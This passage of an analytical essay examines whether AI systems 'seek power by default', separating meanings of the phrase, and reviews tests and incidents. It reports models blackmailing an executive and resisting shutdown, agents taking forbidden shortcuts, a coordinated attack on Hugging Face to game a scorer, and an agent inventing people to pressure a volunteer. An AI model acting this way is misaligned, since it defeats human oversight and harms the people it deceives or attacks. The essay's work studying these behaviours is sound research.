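Four arguments come up most often. Omohundro argued that advanced systems will pursue resources and survival as means to their goals unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim that most goals favor keeping options open. Cotra argued that a company taking only basic precautions would probably end up with a model that takes control from people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with methods like today's to take control too.

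The assistant that forecasts sales has 100 hours of computing time a week, and 200 would help it. The claim about most goals and options can be true whatever this assistant does, because it concerns goals the assistant might have had. The claim about unprevented power as a means fits if a version trained only for accuracy would see that the extra hours would help and try to get them, even if it only asked its manager. The claim about unprevented power over people fits only if that version would also take the design team's hours after the manager refused. The claim about current training and power over people fits only if the version on sale, which the company has also trained to accept a refusal, would still take them. The company could test whether its product would do this, at least where only computing time is at stake.

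### An argument that changes its meaning twice

Someone who accepts the claim about most goals and options can end up believing the claim about current training and power over people without noticing the difference. Here is an argument that gets there in five lines, with the reading each line needs in brackets:

1. By default, AI agents seek power. (*most goals, power as options*)
2. AI companies are now training AI agents.
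3. So, by default, the agents that companies are now training will seek power. (*current training, power as options*)
4. An agent that seeks power tries to take control from whoever has it, and people have it now. (*power over people*)
5. So, by default, the agents that companies are now training will try to take control from people. (*current training, power over people*)

"By default" changes meaning between lines 1 and 3. If a theorem about rearranging rewards supports line 1, then line 1 covers every agent those rearrangements could produce, with each agent counted equally. Line 3 is about agents whose goals came from particular data, rewards and safety training.

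"Seeks power" changes meaning in line 4. A robot that avoids breaking a vase seeks power in line 3's sense, because it keeps its options open, but it takes nothing from anyone. Line 4 is therefore false if the phrase keeps that meaning. It is plausible only for agents that want control over people, and the first three lines don't show that companies are training such agents.

The argument still fails if its terms keep the same meanings throughout. If every line is about current training and power over people, the conclusion follows, but it is already contained in line 1, and a theorem about possible rewards no longer supports that line. If every line is about most goals and options, there is good support for line 1 but none for line 5.

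The five lines are an illustration. Turner and colleagues do not argue this way, because they present the step from keeping options open to taking resources from others as a conjecture. Thorstad still accuses them of "premise shifting", because he thinks they argue for a different claim from the one the case for catastrophe needs.

### From useful to catastrophic

The twelve claims leave out how much power an agent would seek and what it would do to get it. Thorstad separates three claims that differ on exactly this:

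- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money, would make an agent's final goal more likely to come about, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

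Thorstad illustrates all three with money. He pursues it, since he wants his salary every month, but his scruples would keep him from robbing a bank. He admits to bending them from time to time, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Hardly anyone goes further and seeks total and permanent control over humanity, because people expect to fail and most also find the prospect unappealing.

Goal Realization is about individual goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, which have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one. Thorstad points out that many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. For example, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini define it as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. That definition includes no prediction about behavior.

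Thorstad is right that the argument for catastrophe requires a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, but it may not require one as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In his summary of Carlsmith's argument, only "some" misaligned systems have to seek power over humans in high-impact ways. One sufficiently capable system might be enough, even if most intelligent agents would never seek such power. But instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to apply to nearly every agent. If it applies only to a few, anyone who relies on this weaker claim needs another reason to think that one of those few will be built and used.

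### Stating the missing premises

The five-line argument stops equivocating if somebody adds its missing steps as premises:

- The agents that companies are now training resemble most possible agents in preferring positions with more options.
- These agents will be able to reach positions with more options by taking control from people, and they will choose to do so.

The conclusion now follows without any change of meaning. Either premise may be false, but a critic has to say which one and why. People often leave out premises they take for granted, so an omission doesn't necessarily mean they are confused. Gallow grants a premise much like the first, for the sake of argument, when he supposes that desires formed without careful planning are a random sample of all possible desires.

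Once the premises are explicit, people can also put numbers on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 75 percent of possible agents prefer more options, but only 10 percent of trained agents do, and 5 percent of those trained agents would take control from people to get more options. Then 0.5 percent of trained agents would try to take control. The 75 percent isn't used in this calculation because it describes possible agents, not trained ones. If it stayed the same, but 60 percent of trained agents preferred more options and half of those would take control to get them, the result would be 30 percent.

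Tarsney fills the gap differently, with two premises. The first is that if agents have a default tendency to pursue some goal, it is at least hard to be very confident, before first deploying a new agent, that training has removed that tendency. Two claims support this premise. One is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so an agent's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. The other is *alignment difficulty*, the claim that it is hard to give an agent the values you want, or at least hard to know that you have succeeded before it has a chance to act.

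With this premise, Tarsney concludes that developers should not be extremely confident that a new agent won't seek power. This conclusion is more modest than line 3 because it doesn't predict that the agent will seek power, but it may still be enough to justify caution about a system that could do irreversible harm.

The orthogonality thesis and the claim that alignment is difficult both need more evidence. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination may be very rare in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, calls this thesis about possibility a motte (an easily defended position) and argues that people who swap it for something stronger exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Tarsney uses the thesis more carefully, combining it with the claim that alignment is difficult. But he doesn't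 defend that claim, and he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will turn out to be hard. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built from language models are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Tarsney's second premise is that an agent with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would pose catastrophic risks. He gives three reasons someone might believe this, and each depends on something different:

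- The agent would probably succeed, people would lose power as a result, and that loss would be a catastrophe in itself. This requires the agent's gain to be people's loss, which it need not be, as Tarsney's example of the agreeable friends ordering pizza shows.
- The agent would use its power to achieve its final goals, and these would be disastrous for people, like turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. This depends on what goals training gave it.
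- The agent's best way of gaining or keeping power would be to kill or enslave people so that they couldn't threaten it. This requires cooperation with people to be a worse option for the agent.

Tarsney does not defend any of these either, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument. He aims to support only the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

### What has to be true of the agent

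Carlsmith takes a more detailed approach in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He asks what has to be true of an AI and its situation before it will seek power in the way people fear. He had listed the conditions for the extreme case, an AI that tries to take over the world, in an earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. In that post he admits that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs such an AI would face.

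| Type | Condition | How an AI or a person can fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | It can make plans and carry them out. | A chess program can plan only chess moves. |
| Agency | Planning drives its behavior in the case at hand. | A language model able to plan may not choose its words that way. |
| Agency | It sticks to its plans. | Someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. |
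| Agency | It considers plans for a takeover. | A sociopath never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbor. |
| Motivation | It cares about causing some outcome in the world. | An AI might care only about following certain rules. |
| Motivation | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead. | Someone who has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no time to take over the world. |
| Incentives | It prefers its best takeover plan to its best alternative. | An employee would like the company's money but thinks stealing is wrong. |

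Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, "by default", mainly because people want to build such agents. An assistant that can run a company or organize a birthday party has to make plans, stick to them and care how things turn out. He thinks existing agents meet many of the conditions. His "by default" is closest to the current-training reading, although it also covers what companies will choose to build next.

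A weak point in this case is how far into the future the AI cares about outcomes, which still needs evidence from trained systems. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for an AI that cares about the whole future, and many useful tasks are over quickly. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help. Other tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, require patience. Developers might also produce a long-term goal by accident, for example if an AI trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

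Carlsmith is much less sure that AIs will meet the incentive condition, which depends on five things. If we follow his simplifying assumption that the AI weighs outcomes by their probabilities, it will attempt a takeover when

*p*(*G* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

- *p* is the AI's estimate of its chance of success.
- *G* is how much it values the world it would control afterwards.
- *c* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
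- *F* is how much it values the result of a failed attempt.
- *N* is how much it values the best thing it could do instead.

Bostrom imagined an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that it has made one (*N* = 0.999). Control of the world would make it certain (*G* = 1), a failed takeover would lead people to destroy the paperclip (*F* = 0), and the AI has no scruples (*c* = 0). With a 99 percent chance of success, a takeover has an expected value of 0.99, which is less than *N*, so the AI doesn't attempt one. With a 99.99 percent chance, it does. But if the AI then has even a small scruple about the only available method (*c* = 0.01), the expected value falls to about 0.99, and it doesn't attempt a takeover.

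Carlsmith uses this example to show how easy a takeover has to be in the classic argument. That argument assumes an AI so powerful that it is almost certain to succeed, with so many routes to control that it can find one its scruples don't rule out. A slight preference for a world it controls is then enough to make it take over. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and could help people guard against it. He also warns that people who rely on some AIs to restrain others are in trouble if the AIs team up or each stop working for people.

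Two readers of the earlier post disagreed about *N*. One expected a misaligned AI to share almost none of our values and to see almost no value in any option people would regard as benign. If *N* is close to 0 and the other figures are as before, the AI will attempt a takeover even with a tiny chance of success. The other reader thought an AI could sell its labor, get rich lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips, so it would have little reason to risk a war. If that raises *N* to 0.9, the AI needs a better than 90 percent chance of success before it will attempt a takeover. Another reply was that people might also lose control lawfully, for instance if an AI invented an ideology that persuaded them to give it up. Carlsmith's framework shows where these disagreements lie, but settling them requires evidence about what trained systems value and what they could do. He calls it a "notably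 open empirical question" whether developers can shape an AI's motives well enough.

### Why the slide is easy to miss

"AI agents seek power" is a *generic* sentence, one that generalizes about a category without specifying how many members it covers. "Ravens are black" is another, and one white raven doesn't refute it. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though they know that most don't, but they reject "Canadians are right-handed" despite knowing that most are.

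*Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) compares how much evidence people need before they accept a generic statement with how much they infer from it. Its four experiments used statements about unfamiliar animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants judged this statement true even when only 10 or 30 percent of lorches had purple feathers, but they also took it to mean that nearly all lorches have them. One person could therefore make the statement because 10 percent of lorches have purple feathers, and another could hear it and expect them on almost every lorch.

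The experiments did not test claims about AI. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that researchers still knew little about how far the pattern extends beyond unfamiliar animals. If it extends to AI, a speaker might say "AI agents seek power" because a few trained systems have done so, and a listener might expect nearly all AI agents to do so.

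Cimpian and colleagues also found that people accept these sentences more readily when the property is dangerous or distinctive. One proposed explanation, described in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026), is that failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) ran three preregistered experiments and confirmed that danger has an effect, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size.

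These findings could help explain how "some" becomes "nearly all", but not how "power" shifts from meaning options to meaning control over people. A more likely reason for the second shift is that "power" often means power over people in everyday English, so readers who haven't seen a technical definition will assume the everyday one. "AI agents" is also less definite than "ravens", which refers to real birds, because it could mean the agents that companies sell or all the agents anyone could imagine.

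Other words in the argument can also change meaning. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes this point about "goal-directedness". Commercial pressure and training may favor systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but it is unclear whether being goal-directed in that sense implies a zealous drive to control the universe. In the five-line argument, the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem always follow the best available plan, while the agents that companies are training may plan badly or give up halfway.

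### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to test whether a disagreement is only about words. The people involved restate their claims without the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. People who agree on what "planet" means will probably agree on whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on what "killed" means can still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Chalmers accepts that it sometimes matters what a word covers, but he regards merely verbal disputes as obstacles to understanding.

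The engineer and the philosopher who argued over whether AI systems will seek power by default already agree on the facts, so their dispute would end if they stopped using the phrases "seek power" and "by default." They would still disagree with someone who thinks that even a system built without attention to safety would leave resources alone.

Without the disputed words, the five lines become:

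1. For most ways of assigning rewards, the best plan keeps more outcomes within reach.
2. Companies are now training software that makes and carries out plans.
3. So this software will usually keep more outcomes within its reach.
4. Software that keeps more outcomes within its reach will try to stop people from overruling it.
5. So this software will usually try to stop people from overruling it.

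Line 3 doesn't follow from the first two lines, which contain no information about which rewards companies use or what the software learns from them. Line 4 is false as a general rule, because a program that saves a backup keeps more outcomes within its reach without stopping anyone from doing anything.

We also need to check that the replacement words keep one meaning. If we had replaced "power" with "control", the argument could still have moved from control over a computer to control over people.

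### Asking for a possible world

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence like ours, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal without reflecting on whether the goal is worth pursuing.

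Müller and Cannon also test the argument with one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt that it is compatible with every goal, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligent system should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would escape human control, since a program can be superhuman at chess and know nothing about the world beyond the board.

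The LessWrong post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* invited objections ("xrisk" means existential risk). One reader pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligent AI believe only that it *could* be out of control, and the reply conceded that the argument might need a different form. Another objection was that an agent can consider a moral claim without being moved by it.

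Another reader asked them to describe a possible world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. They answered that they had the more modest aim of looking for a sound argument for existential risk. They had not found one, and they thought the challenge was for somebody to present one.

The request was fair, because an argument is invalid only if its premises could be true and its conclusion false. We can meet it by imagining a world where superintelligent AI is coming and nobody can control it, and where instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, but every system with general intelligence thinks about its goals and abandons the harmful ones. There is no existential risk from AI in that world, so the argument as Müller and Cannon write it is invalid. But it would be rash to assume that we live in that world. The same reader noted that people can also reflect on their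 goals, and that they have done terrible things when given absolute power.

We can test the five-line argument in the same way. In a world where companies have trained agents that finish their tasks, accept shutdown and turn down access they don't need, Turner and colleagues' theorem is still true, since it is mathematics. Companies still train agents, but no agent tries to take control. The premise that trained agents resemble most possible agents is false in this world.

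Line 3 could be true while line 5 is false. Trained agents could want all the options they can get, but the easiest way to get more could be to rent computers that nobody else needs. If no agent is powerful enough to make trying to control people worth the risk, the agents have no good reason to get their options that way.

A single imaginary world can show that an argument is invalid, but not that its conclusion is unlikely. A doctor can be right to warn a patient that an infection will probably spread without antibiotics, even though the patient might recover by luck. To judge how reassuring either world is, we would need to know whether trained agents accept more access than their task requires when it is offered, and whether they override somebody when that is the only way to get it.

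## What tests and incidents show under each meaning

A test can support the no-effort reading, the current-training reading or both, depending on which safeguards were in place. Suppose the sales assistant takes the design team's computing hours even though the company has trained it to accept a refusal. This supports the current-training reading, and also the no-effort reading, because an assistant without that training would probably have taken the hours too. If the assistant takes the hours only after the company has switched a safeguard off, the result supports the no-effort reading alone. If it leaves the hours alone with every safeguard on, the test shows how the product behaves, but not how it would behave without the safeguards.

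Safeguards include safety training, which changes what a model tends to do, instructions that forbid an action, *classifiers*, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies, and people who watch the model while it works. Testers can leave out instructions and monitoring, and developers can switch off classifiers for them, but nobody can switch off training in the same way. A model tested "without safeguards" has therefore usually still had some safety training. Such a test also can't measure what most possible goals would lead an agent to do, because every model in it got its goals from training or its instructions.

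### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main version, researchers instructed the model to serve American interests. The model then learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and would replace it that afternoon with a model that had opposite goals. The researchers wrote the emails so that honest appeals looked hopeless, and they kept revising the prompts to make two of Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave.

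In a scenario built to provoke blackmail, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96 of 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80, GPT-4o in 15, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. These models had their usual safety training, so the results bear on the reading of "by default" that means "with current training". They show that the training of the time had not removed the behavior from most of the models, at least in this scenario. They don't show how often models would blackmail people in actual use, and Anthropic knew of no case outside tests.

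An article in Lawfare argues that the transcripts leave little doubt that the models acted deliberately, though it does not claim that they have "true" intentions. GPT-4.5 wrote about an imminent threat to its existence before deciding to use the affair. But the researchers had told the models to deliberate in writing, and Anthropic warns that such reasoning may not match the process that produces the behavior. Comparing versions of the scenario is a better way to learn about motives. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would pursue the same goals. In another, the model faced no threat of replacement, but the company was abandoning the model's assigned goal, and the model could leak secret blueprints to a rival that shared that goal.

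| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 usually used blackmail when being replaced would defeat its assigned goal, and almost never when it wouldn't, as we would expect if it treated staying in use as a means to that goal. Claude Opus 4 usually used blackmail in both cases, which might suggest that it valued staying in use as an end. However, in the version where replacement didn't threaten their goals, models sometimes doubted that the replacement really shared those goals, or reasoned that the company must be worse off without them. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup. When the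 researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

The leaks are hard to count as power-seeking in any of the four senses. The researchers made clear that leaking the blueprints would not give the model more influence at the company. In Carlsmith's terms, the behavior was misaligned but not power-seeking.

The researchers also tried eight different goals in the leak scenario. Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints with every goal, at rates from 2 percent when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84 percent when its goal was individual autonomy. The behavior evidently didn't depend on one particular goal, but this isn't evidence for the most-goals reading, because people chose the eight goals, the same trained model received all of them, and the model gained no power by leaking.

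Instructions that forbade using personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent but did not eliminate it. In a separate version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

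Anthropic then changed its safety training. *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test. The 96 percent figure therefore reflects an older training method. The perfect scores are also limited evidence, because a model that behaves much better when it suspects a test could get one by recognizing the scenario.

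Blockport's *Anthropic*, a news report on the retraining, describes experiments with smaller models. Training them on scenarios like the blackmail test, with examples of an assistant behaving well, reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the misbehavior would be wrong, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

In a statement quoted by the news site Parameter, Anthropic traces the original blackmail behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, the model may have been imitating a familiar character without working out what would serve its goals. That could explain why Claude Opus 4 resisted being replaced by a model with the same goals. It fits GPT-4.1 less well, since the threat of replacement alone had almost no effect on it.

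### Shutdown during a mathematics task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested shutdown in a much less dramatic setting. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues report more than 100,000 runs with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of simple math problems. Partway through, it was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway.

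*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. An instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction was given priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade had also used that wording in its earlier post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*.

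All three models had safety training, so the high rates show what that training produced when the instructions didn't address the matter. The lower rates show how much one simple precaution, a clear instruction, helped. People could draw opposite conclusions about the default from the same experiment, depending on whether they count a clear instruction as part of normal use or as a special safeguard.

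Thorstad thinks the study provides little support for expecting resistance in a catastrophe, because the models faced a single harmless task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions reduced it further. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems right about models in general, but it is less reassuring to anyone who worries about the least careful company, because even one model that ignores a plain instruction may cause trouble.

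In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test with a stricter standard. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it asked for the next problem at once, so saving its work first counted as a failure. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs with the original instructions and in 84 percent when a warning told it to allow shutdown. When the instructions explained how to comply and gave shutdown priority over the task, it complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked in every run with o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

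In another version, the shutdown message arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run. Staying on could no longer help with the task, just as the computing hours offered in the sales assistant test can't improve the assistant's forecast. A model that strongly valued staying on for its own sake should still have resisted. The result counts against power as an end, although Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models' readiness to follow instructions could hide a mild preference for staying on.

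They attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. In a third of the runs where the model failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Clearer instructions would have stopped the resistance under another explanation too, as one reader of the post pointed out. A model may have understood from the start that it was supposed to shut down, but resisted because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. It might then comply with the new instructions because it gives more weight to an explicit priority than to finishing. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that misunderstood from one that understood and tried to stay on as a means of finishing.

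In the discussion, one of the researchers distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would stop its particular task, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The reader thought the narrow kind was dangerous enough, because if each new copy of a model works out that power would help with whatever goal it has been given, all the copies will seek power, even without a lasting goal in common. The researcher replied that people who control the goal can also add constraints in plain language and tell the model that these come first. They disagree about whether such constraints will keep working as models become more capable, which can't be settled by a few instructions that worked in one simple setting.

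### Making the shortcut useless

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to separate the explanations by changing one feature of a task at a time. They gave ten models seven office-like computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a model has to keep cloud services running when the budget falls short. It can reduce usage or ask for more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval, like the sales assistant that takes the design team's hours. In another, the model has to finish an analysis before its machine is switched off, and it can interfere with the shutdown. The prompts did not mention the shortcuts.

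Each model attempted every version of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. The rate varied with the conditions, each of which covered 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure available | 1.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| The same, with vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
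| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The most direct attempt to detect power-seeking as a means compares the two conditions that permitted the shortcut. The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it was useless. If they had been taking it out of a fixed habit, or simply because they had permission, they should have continued. This comparison does not cover disobedience, because the models had permission in both conditions. The evidence about forbidden shortcuts comes from blocking the official procedure, which raised the rate of such shortcuts from 1.9 to 17.6 percent.

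Vague rules more than tripled the rate of this behavior, so misunderstanding explains some of it, but probably not most. In a closer audit, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts to complete the job. In 69 of these, the model had opened the relevant policy, or another document that set out the limits, before it acted. In 74, it had tried the official procedure first. Opening a policy doesn't prove that a model understood it, but a model that takes a forbidden shortcut after the official procedure fails doesn't seem confused about its task.

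A more flexible habit is harder to rule out. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) suggests that training may accidentally reward models for getting around obstacles. A model with that habit would try any tool that might complete its job and ignore the useless ones, so it would produce the same results as a model that represents the shortcut as useful. Researchers could distinguish the two by offering an unfamiliar but useful tool, like the weather database offered to the sales assistant, but they would need to know what the training contained to choose one.

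*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias* proposes giving a model the same decision about replacing one AI system with another twice, first as the system in use and then as its possible replacement. If the model exaggerates the drawbacks of switching only when it would be replaced, its own position is affecting its judgment. This result would not show whether the model values that position as an end, values it as a means, or doesn't value it and is imitating the way people defend their jobs.

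In *Instrumental Choices*, results varied as much between models as between conditions. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Current training therefore has no single result, even among models available in the same year. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested the two Gemini models on three jobs with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in 4 of 18 when the instructions reminded them of the policy. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck had the same effect.

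### Two incidents in July 2026

Researchers staged all of these tests, which limits what they reveal about ordinary use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses, not that the behavior is unlikely. They found no strong grounds in any study for expecting its results to carry over to real use. They also acknowledge that their selection probably includes too many striking results, because such results attract attention.

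In two later incidents, AI agents acted against real organizations and people. One began when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR based its findings partly on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, which it analyzed with AI tools that were often unreliable.

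Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They began looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. On this account, they pursued access as a means to passing the test. Gaining it also took some control away from the people entitled to it, so the incident involves power over people in a limited sense, but there is no sign that the agents wanted to rule anyone. Misread instructions don't explain the attack well, because agents joined it despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.

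Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work traceable to that coordinator. The agents may have adopted a shared goal, or they may have learned in training to cooperate on whatever others were doing.

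The agents included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The incident is evidence about what OpenAI's training had produced by that summer, but it happened under conditions that few customers would create. The numbers don't show how often agents behave this way, because those that didn't take part may never have discovered that they could communicate.

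The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organizations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

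This is the closest of these cases to a no-effort baseline. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' classifiers switched off. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and had no monitoring designed to catch such behavior during a run. But the models still had their alignment training, and AISI had previously seen no clear need for such instructions with models trained that way. The incident therefore supports a claim about what can happen when developers rely on training alone. It doesn't show what the publicly available versions would do with their classifiers on, or what the models would have done without alignment training.

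AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the exercise, which again suggests that they sought power as a means to an end. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, much like the blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices*. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

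It is harder to say whether an agent was seeking power over people. The volunteer refused, so the agent gained no control over him. Whether it tried to depends on what it thought it was doing, and AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents believed that the people were real. If an agent thought it was deceiving characters in an exercise, it was mistaken, but it was no less dangerous to the volunteer.

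The role of training in the Hugging Face case is still unclear because METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents from OpenAI's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehavior. If they did, the agents may have learned a habit of cheating, and developers might remove it by changing the rewards. If the agents instead worked out on their own that breaking into another company would help, developers would have to change what the agents are willing to do to get a passing score.

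## When sceptics are accused of attacking a claim nobody made

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American in September 2019, before any of these tests or incidents. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored those that had one. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have such an instinct, however intelligent they became.

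In the article, Zador and LeCun argue that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world. They reject the idea that it would seek power as an end in itself. Their examples of this idea are HAL, the computer that turns on a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They don't name any researcher who holds it. Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* has a similar target and traces fear of a robot apocalypse partly to belief in a "Nietzschean will to power".

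Omohundro and Bostrom had made a different argument, that an AI would pursue survival and resources as means to whatever goal it had. Omohundro defined "drives" as tendencies, though the word suggests urges. The article is therefore a fair criticism of the films and of anyone who treats them as forecasts. It becomes a straw man when Zador and LeCun conclude that machines are unlikely to end up controlling people by accident. That conclusion covers every route to a takeover, including the one Omohundro and Bostrom described. The article comes closest to addressing that route when it mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being.

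One of the article's examples suggests why power might be useful as a means. Zador and LeCun write that male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. On this account, elephants compete for dominance when it brings them something else, such as the chance to mate. This pattern came from evolution rather than planning, but a machine that could plan might identify the same kind of advantage.

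### The robot that fetches coffee

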